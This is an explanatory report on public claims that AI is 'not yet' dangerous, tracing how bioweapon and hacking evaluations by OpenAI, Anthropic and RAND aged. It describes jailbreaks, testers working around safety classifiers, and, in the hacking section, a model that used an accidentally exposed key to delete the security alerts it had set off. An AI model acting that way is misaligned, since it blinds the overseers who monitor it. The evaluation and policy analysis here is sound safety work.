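# Claims that AI is not yet dangerous: how they have aged and how to make them checkable

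## What does it mean to say that AI is not dangerous yet?

A time-qualified reassurance is a public claim that artificial intelligence (AI) poses no serious risk of some kind now, worded to allow that this could change. AI companies, government officials and commentators all make such claims, using qualifiers like "yet", "at this time", "for now" and "current models". The claims are mostly about the risks that AI will help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them break into computer systems, or act on its own in ways nobody can stop.

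A recent example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report said in February 2026 that current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control for good, and that they were improving in relevant areas. Both claims may be right, but someone who reads this statement a year later cannot tell from it whether it still holds or when to check again.

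### How developers test for danger

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its 2023 summit on AI safety, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Because the most advanced models change, a claim about "frontier models" covers a different set each year. Frontier developers are the organisations that design and train these models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only a handful of private companies as frontier developers, leaving out firms that build products on other people's models.

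With each major model, a frontier developer usually publishes a system card, which reports its tests and how it classified the model's risk. The card is normally based on a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer says it must strengthen its protections. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the "medium" level in Microsoft's framework if it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate. A model could easily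 be past Microsoft's medium level but short of OpenAI's High threshold, so two people could agree about what it can do and still disagree about whether it is "dangerous yet".

"Help" in these policies means uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, so it depends on what those resources are. OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021. An early version of Anthropic's policy used "today's baseline level of risk" from search engines and textbooks, where "today" might mean the day the policy was written or the day it is read. If the baseline moves, each new model passes if it is only slightly more helpful than what people already have, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one.

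A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold. Rule-outs are easiest when models are weak. Holden Karnofsky observed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that most tests are far easier than the real task. A model that does badly on questions about biology is very unlikely to guide an amateur through making a weapon, so its failure is reassuring. Once models pass the easy tests, their developers have to say they "cannot rule out" the dangerous ability, which means the evidence no longer shows that the model is below the threshold, not that anyone has shown it is above. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers reached that position on biological weapons in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards.

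A rule-out also depends on how well the tester draws out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. The UK government paper lists ways to get more from a model after its main training: better prompts, tools such as web browsers, "scaffolds" (software that lets the model plan and act step by step), and further training on specialised data. These cost little compared with the original training, and many people can use them. A released model may therefore do more a year after release than it did in its developer's tests.

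### Ability, forecast and protection

People use "not dangerous yet" to make three claims that need different evidence. An ability claim is that no current model can do a particular harmful thing. A forecast is that no model will be able to do it before some date. A protection claim is that a model might be able to do it, but safeguards prevent it.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, uses an analogy that helps distinguish a lack of ability from protection. Suppose someone wants assurance that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, who is unable to steal it, or he might be in jail, in which case he may be able to steal it and the assurance depends entirely on the jail. To extend the analogy, a forecast is a guess about how fast the infant will grow up. The paper also describes a robber who could steal but does not, which corresponds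 to the hope that an AI system will behave well of its own accord even though it is able to cause harm.

An ability claim stops being true when someone builds a stronger model or finds a way to make an existing one more capable. A protection claim can stop being true overnight, even if the model hasn't changed, because a user finds a "jailbreak" (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals) or a thief copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Some developers publish the weights themselves. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so protection claims about these open-weight models give much less assurance than ability claims.

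A forecast that names a test and a date can clearly be shown to be wrong. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls an economics professor who bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably score an A on his exam before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which was an A, and the professor conceded years before his deadline.

A company may write "our model cannot do this" one year and "our model is safe" the next, and a casual reader will think the two claims mean the same thing, although the company's models have gained the ability in between. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to change their argument in roughly this way, from inability for current systems to safeguards or good behaviour for more capable ones. The change seems legitimate to methodical readers only if the developer makes it explicit.

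### The seven parts of a complete claim

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already have a format for claims of this kind, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a frontier model. They treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

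A public statement is much shorter than a safety case, but a reader who wants to rely on it needs answers to similar questions:

1. Which system? It may be one named model, one company's models, or every model in existence.
2. Which harm?
3. Which threshold? The author has to say how much ability would count as dangerous.
4. What evidence? This includes which models the testers used, and when.
5. What period of validity? That is the time for which the author means the claim to hold.
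6. What ending condition? This is an observation, named in advance, that would withdraw the claim.
7. What happens when it ends?

Nobody fits all of this into a sentence. It is enough if the missing parts are somewhere a reader can find them.

### One sentence, taken apart

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published on 13 September 2024, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that "even the most powerful AI models today are not yet capable enough" to pose catastrophic risks, and warned in the same sentence of fast and hard-to-predict changes in the coming years. The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated ability, stated protections will be in place or work will stop. Four months later, Karnofsky argued that waiting for a rigorous understanding of AI risk could mean waiting until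 the risk was already too high. Saying that AI is "not yet" dangerous is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the speaker wants to do nothing.

The sentence refers to "the most powerful AI models today" without naming them. A note much later in the paper cites the published cards for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. But the group was already changing, because OpenAI released o1-preview that same month. METR records that OpenAI rated it "medium" risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. This is well short of what Karnofsky had in mind, but the three cards could not have shown whether the claim held for a newer model.

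The harm is described only as "such risks," which refers to the catastrophic risks to international security mentioned in the previous sentence. These include cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

The threshold, meaning how capable AI would have to be, is harder to find. Further on, Karnofsky describes a "tripwire" for weapons, which is the "if" part of an if-then commitment. The tripwire is AI that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the footnotes, he suggests that this person has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and that a substantial chance is, for instance, more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The September paper has no worked-out threshold for hacking, but Karnofsky proposed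 some that December, including AI that could raise a moderately resourced state's hackers to the level of the top intelligence services.

The sentence offers no evidence, but the paper cites a press release from RAND, an American research institute, under the headline that current AI does not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. In the underlying study, RAND (2024) had teams play malign groups planning such an attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, others had only the internet, and experts scored their plans. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there were fifteen teams of three people and that the two chatbots were not named. RAND was testing models "as of summer 2023", so the evidence was about a year older than the "today" in the claim it was cited to support, and it concerned written plans rather than laboratory work.

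The system cards were not much firmer. Anthropic's testers found what they believed was a minor gain in accuracy for people using Claude 3 without safeguards, and suspected that in some other tests they had not elicited everything the model could do. Karnofsky seems to have been aware of the limits. His wording softens from "are not yet" in the opening to "likely lack" a few paragraphs later and "it seems" towards the end.

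The paper does not specify how long its claim is valid, in this sentence or elsewhere. A footnote includes the caveat that new ways of enhancing models after training could change the conclusion, but no estimate of when.

The Carnegie Endowment paper comes close to stating an ending condition. It describes an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise try to make a weapon, some with the model and some without. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggests harmless stand-ins, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans but is about as hard to work with. A high success rate in such a trial would be a good reason to withdraw the claim. But Karnofsky does not commit to a particular result or say who should run the trial.

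The proposal is most complete on what should happen once a model reaches the tripwire. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Because this was a proposal in a think-tank paper, it did not bind anyone.

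Quoting the sentence without the paper leaves out nearly all of this. Even the word that limits the claim to the present can be dropped. RAND's headline was about "current" AI, but the conclusion Walsh quotes from the final report and press release is about large language models in general.

### When a true claim lapses

If Karnofsky was right on 13 September 2024, it will always be true that the models of that day were not capable enough. But repeating his claim in the present tense can stop being justified.

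RAND's publications show the difference between a reassurance that has gone out of date and one that was wrong from the start. At the end of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title nearly reverses the headline from January 2024. Both can be right, since they are about different models. But Brent and McKelvey also argue that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security because they rely too heavily on the idea that making weapons takes hands-on skill. If an earlier reassurance rested on that mistake, it was unsound from the start. That is a more serious charge than being out of date, so a critic has to show which of the two happened.

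Elicitation makes this harder to judge. If a new scaffold lets a two-year-old model do something dangerous, the status of its developer's earlier safety claim depends on what the developer said. A claim only that the model failed certain tests under certain conditions was true when made and is now out of date, but a claim that nobody could get the model to do it was, although nobody knew it, false from the start.

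A claim that will stop being true can still be worth making, as long as somebody notices when it does. Protections cost money and can hold up useful work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. An accurate "not yet" gives governments grounds to hold off on the most burdensome measures while they prepare. It also lets people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do when it does, which is a large part of why if-then commitments appealed to Karnofsky.

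### Four outcomes

An old reassurance can have met one of four fates. The cases in the table are invented.

| Outcome | What happened | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The claim was still true at the end of its period | A company says in January that its model will not break into a test network unaided this year; by December it has not. |
| Overtaken as forecast | The claim stopped being true roughly when, or under the condition that, its author had said it would | A minister says models cannot do this but probably will within a year; one does after ten months. |
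| Overtaken without warning | The claim stopped being true and its author had given no usable notice | A company writes "not at this time" in June; its August model can do it. |
| Replaced | The author changed the terms before anyone could test the claim | A company promises new safeguards at a score of 50; its models reach 45 and it adopts a different test. |

Some cases will be hard to place. A lapse counts as a forecast only if the author gave a date, a range of dates or a condition that could have turned out wrong. A general caution such as "the coming years could see fast changes" could hardly turn out wrong, so it does not qualify. Replacing the test is not always an evasion, because the new one may be better, but it leaves the original claim without a result. If an author gave no period of validity, the most anyone can say is that the claim has held so far. A claim that was already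 wrong when its author made it was a mistake, however long it took to come to light, and belongs in none of the four rows.

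## How did claims about AI and biological weapons change?

In the summer of 2023, the head of one leading AI company said its models could give patchy help with biological weapons. Two years later, his company and its main rival were releasing models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out a dangerous level of help. The laboratory evidence published since then is more reassuring than that change suggests.

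### A warning with a date

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that some steps in using biology to cause harm need knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. AI systems at the time could supply some of that knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems Anthropic expected in "2-3 years" suggested a "substantial risk" that they would supply all of it, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

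The last condition affects how to judge the forecast, though it is missing from the spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. AI companies did add guardrails, so the absence of an attack neither confirms nor refutes what Amodei wrote. Because guardrails limit what users can get from a model without changing what it is able to do, the fairest test is whether models with their safeguards switched off could fill in the missing pieces between July 2025 and July 2026.

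Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. He offered senators private briefings but, for security reasons, described the study publicly only in outline, so the public could not check it.

### Two experiments that found little

In January 2024, two organisations published experiments that outsiders could examine. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five written research tasks. Specialists from the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, then graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

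On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-4 did not make people faster or their answers more original. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

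The words "at most" claim more than a trial of this size can support. Suppose that scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) of one unit. The average of 25 people then has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.55. A true effect of exactly 0.55 would pass that mark only half the time, because chance lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it. To pass it four times out of five, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

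(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.28 ≈ 0.8

With 25 people per arm, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A difference that large would put the average person with GPT-4 ahead of nearly four in five people without it. OpenAI used a one-sided test, which detects only improvement and lowers the minimum to about 0.7, but its correction for multiple comparisons raises the minimum again. Correcting for the five tasks alone raises it to about 0.9.

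If the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the trial would be compatible with a true gain of anything from almost nothing to about 1.7 points out of ten. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly because of cost and time, and partly because every participant learned something about a dangerous subject.

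Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction. Statisticians use it to stop researchers from running dozens of tests and reporting only the one that happens to come out positive. Marcus argued that OpenAI had nothing to correct for because it had a single obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its paper that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. It also wrote that missing a danger in this field could be far worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason not to make the test stricter.

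Some of Marcus's other points are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that the chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin tosses are. He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur by chance about one time in six.

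Walsh criticized the scoring because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who knew nearly everything could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing, which could have hidden a real benefit of using the model.

The other experiment, the RAND study that Karnofsky relied on for his "not yet", was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Its main comparison was between four teams with only the internet and eight that also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to plan a biological attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

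Twelve teams are too few to reliably reveal anything but a very large effect. By the same arithmetic as before, comparing four teams with eight can reliably reveal only a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. Mouton and colleagues found that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The highest-scoring plan came from an extra team of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, but judging by their chat logs, their score seems to have come from careful reading of the scientific literature. Fewer judges scored that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other scores.

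Both experiments also measured the models' abilities and their safeguards together. One of RAND's chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. In OpenAI's trial, the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students' smaller gain may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's safeguards.

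Neither organisation said how long its finding would hold. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning an attack was "currently" beyond the models' abilities, but that they had not measured how far beyond. Without that measurement, nobody could estimate how long the finding would last. OpenAI wrote only that future systems might provide sizable benefits to malicious people.

### OpenAI: from "medium" to "High"

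OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. For biological and chemical weapons, medium meant that a model could help experts, and high meant that it could help novices. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in August 2024 and o1-preview medium a month later. The medium rating was already a change from "at most a mild uplift".

In the system card for o1-preview, OpenAI ruled out the high level, arguing that creating a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. OpenAI was developing a laboratory test of that claim but released the model before it had results, relying on multiple-choice questions in the meantime. On one set, about finding errors in laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 81 percent, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79 percent. On a harder set, a near-final version of the model scored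 39 percent and experts scored 60 percent. Failing an easy test would have supported OpenAI's rating, but o1-preview did not fail the easiest of these. The published scores therefore did not establish that the rating was correct, though it may have been.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, again gave a medium rating, this time to a tool that searches the web and analyses what it finds. OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. In April, OpenAI reported that its new models o3 and o4-mini were still below High. On 18 June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High.

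Twenty-nine days later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks, and treated it as High. But OpenAI called the rating precautionary and wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought releasing the model without the new safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

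A High rating therefore meant that OpenAI had stopped assuming by default that novices couldn't make weapons, though it hadn't shown that they now could. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interpreted the rating as a belief that there was "a risk" of meaningful help, which is about right.

OpenAI has applied the same precaution to later models. In August 2025, it rated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High, using almost identical wording about the lack of definitive evidence. It also treated the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High, including the one it gave to free users.

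### Anthropic: "sufficiently far away" for three months

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models had ASL-2 protections. ASL-3 adds defences against determined misuse and against theft of the model's weights. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

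In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model was "sufficiently far away" from this threshold. The evidence was mixed. In one trial, novices with a model made somewhat better plans than novices without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The model matched or beat people on several automated tests of biological knowledge. Outside experts disagreed about how much the model had improved. On the same page, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

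This is a good example of a reassurance that includes a warning. A reader in February knew which model the claim covered, which threshold it was below and roughly when to check again. The reader did not know how close the model had come to the threshold, because Anthropic keeps some test results and cut-off scores secret.

Three months later, the claim no longer held. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on key tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved less and was not close to the ASL-3 threshold.

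The new claim also contained a "not yet", but this one was about what the company knew. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "we have not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. From May, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was not dangerous, whereas in February the burden of proof had been on anyone who thought its model was.

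Anthropic's reason for reassurance also changed. In February, it argued that the model could not do much harm. By May, the model might have been able to, and Anthropic argued instead that its safeguards would stop people from getting it to. Separate AI models now read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards, and by the launch they and other testers had found a few that might work. Anthropic said that it had fixed these and that it expected the first version of the safeguards to be imperfect.

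Google DeepMind took a similar step in August 2025. It reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached the company's early-warning level for such weapons, which is set below its threshold.

### A trial with real laboratory work

All of these ratings depended heavily on written tests, but the companies expected novices to fail mostly because they lacked practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to measure that skill directly, conducted in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that require skills relevant to biological threats. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind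 and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. By the end, those with AI thought it was less helpful than they had near the beginning, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

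Several secondary results, however, favored the group with AI. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five tasks. The models seemed to help most in cell culture, where 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

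This trial also had too few successes to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, they calculated only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect on beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

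The trial is still the best public evidence that the precautionary ratings of 2025 may have been premature. Participants with AI could use Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule out significant help, throughout the trial, and nearly all of them still failed. That supports OpenAI's 2024 argument about hands-on skills and counts against Brent and McKelvey's view that such skills are a weak barrier. But the participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, and two in five of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A determined group might use the models better, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

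The trial ended in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until February 2026, by which time the companies had newer models. A laboratory trial is much better evidence than a multiple-choice test, but it takes so long that the models tested will usually have been replaced by the time the results are published.

### The next threshold up

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Its reassurances were now about a higher threshold, which a model would meet if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not meet this threshold, and in November it concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.2.

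Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it was probably below the threshold, but they were uneasy about how Anthropic had decided. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have understated its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the unpublished evidence on these weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews major AI releases, agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

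Some evidence suggests that experts benefit more than beginners. In an Anthropic trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Even so, the judges did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

### How the claims scored

The public mostly uses these claims to describe the best models of the time, not only the models they name, so the scores in the table are based on that broader reading.

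| Claim | Notice given | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: AI fills the gaps only "incompletely and unreliably" | Two to three years | After 22 months, Anthropic could not rule out significant help | Overtaken as forecast |
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024: planning an attack is beyond existing models | None, apart from advice to keep watching | At the end of 2025, RAND published the opposite conclusion about newer models | Overtaken without warning |
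| OpenAI, January 2024: "at most a mild uplift" | None, apart from a remark about future systems | After eight months, OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for its help to experts | Overtaken without warning |
| Anthropic, February 2025: "sufficiently far away" | Probably the next model | After three months, Opus 4 needed ASL-3 as a precaution | Overtaken as forecast |
| OpenAI, June 2025: o3 is below High | "Upcoming" models | After 29 days, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High | Overtaken as forecast |
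| Anthropic, November 2026: Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold | No date | Nothing yet | Held so far |

In three of these rows, a company only lost confidence that its models were below a threshold, so Amodei's forecast came true in a weaker form than the one he gave the Senate. He had warned of systems that could fill in "all the missing pieces", but the Cambridge trial, which finished near the start of the period he had named, found that beginners still failed with the best models available.

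The two companies' warnings in 2025 also gave little notice. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had their next models in development when they issued the warnings, so they could already see part of what they were describing. Amodei's claim is the only one in the table that gave governments years to prepare.

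## How did claims about AI and hacking change?

Hacking is easier to test than help with biological weapons, because a tester can build a simulated company network and let a model attack it. The evidence is therefore more direct, and the reassurances are more clearly out of date. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that its best model for hacking was below its High threshold. Less than ten months later, it released a model that it rated Critical, the top level of its framework.

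### GPT-4 and the tools around it

OpenAI wrote in the system card included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 had "significant limitations for cybersecurity operations". Outside experts had tested whether the model could find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use, and write exploits, which take advantage of those flaws. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities and draft convincing phishing emails, but it was poor at writing exploits. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting flaws or moving around a network. The company attributed these weaknesses to the model's tendency to make things up and its limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

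OpenAI did not say when to check again. Thirteen months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) described an agent built from GPT-4 and software that let the model use tools. The agent exploited 87 percent of a set of publicly known flaws, failing on two. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. The agent also exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after the model's training data ended.

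The agent worked from published descriptions of the flaws, so the result was not evidence that GPT-4 could find new ones, and OpenAI may still have been right to doubt that it could. But OpenAI's claim about exploiting flaws was out of date, even though the agent still ran on GPT-4.

### Why a score nearly tripled and the rating stayed the same

OpenAI defines High for hacking as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025) described OpenAI's new programming model as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

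Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag exercises in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 percent in November. In these exercises, players break into deliberately flawed software to retrieve hidden text.

The scoring method partly explains why this did not change the rating. OpenAI ran each exercise 16 times and reported a measure called pass@12, which is roughly the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving an exercise on each attempt, that chance is:

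1 − (1 − p)¹²

This reaches 76 percent when p is about 11 percent. If all the exercises were equally hard, a model that failed eight out of nine attempts would get the same score as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some exercises are harder than others, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's average success rate per attempt was probably higher, but how much higher cannot be calculated from the score alone. The success rate per attempt matters because High is about large-scale attacks, in which repeated failures can alert defenders.

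Capture-the-flag exercises also test separate skills along routes planned in advance. OpenAI used two other tests. One measured how reliably a model found and exploited flaws in web applications on a single attempt, and OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too inconsistent. The other was a set of simulated networks. GPT-5 had failed all four scenarios for which OpenAI listed its results, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight and partly completed another. But these networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack and were tidier than real ones. OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

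An outside security company, Irregular, found no improvement. In its tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, nine of 17 medium ones and none of the six hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and one. Irregular's results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because Irregular did not make full use of compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working after its context window fills up. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement it found to compaction. It had named a limited context window as one of the two weaknesses in GPT-4.

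The rating was therefore defensible, but OpenAI did not define High consistently. In its December post, OpenAI described High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Helping a skilled attacker is a lower bar than automating the attack. Eight days later, OpenAI published another system card with the original definition.

### High, as a precaution

That card was OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published on 18 December for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI repeated word for word that the model was very capable but below the High threshold, and that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. GPT-5.2-Codex had OpenAI's best capture-the-flag score so far, but it passed only eight of 11 simulated networks, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

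On 5 February 2026, 79 days after the first of these warnings, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI had written much the same about biology the previous summer. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's early-warning marks on all three tests.

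The improvement was narrower than the new rating suggests. The capture-the-flag score did not change. On the web-application test, the success rate rose from 87 to 90 percent, but OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. The clearest gain was on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one of the three it failed, the model at first found a key that the test's designers had exposed by mistake and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. It failed once OpenAI fixed the mistake.

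Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its CyScenarioBench, which involves planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The model solved none of the challenges. The High rating was a precaution, and this result suggests it was a fairly cautious one. Four weeks later, OpenAI applied the same protections to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

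### Was Claude Mythos Preview overhyped?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

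Anthropic's warning included a reassurance for defenders that no other AI company would release a model with similar abilities for an estimated six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). About three weeks after the announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in two out of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of two in ten from one of three in ten.

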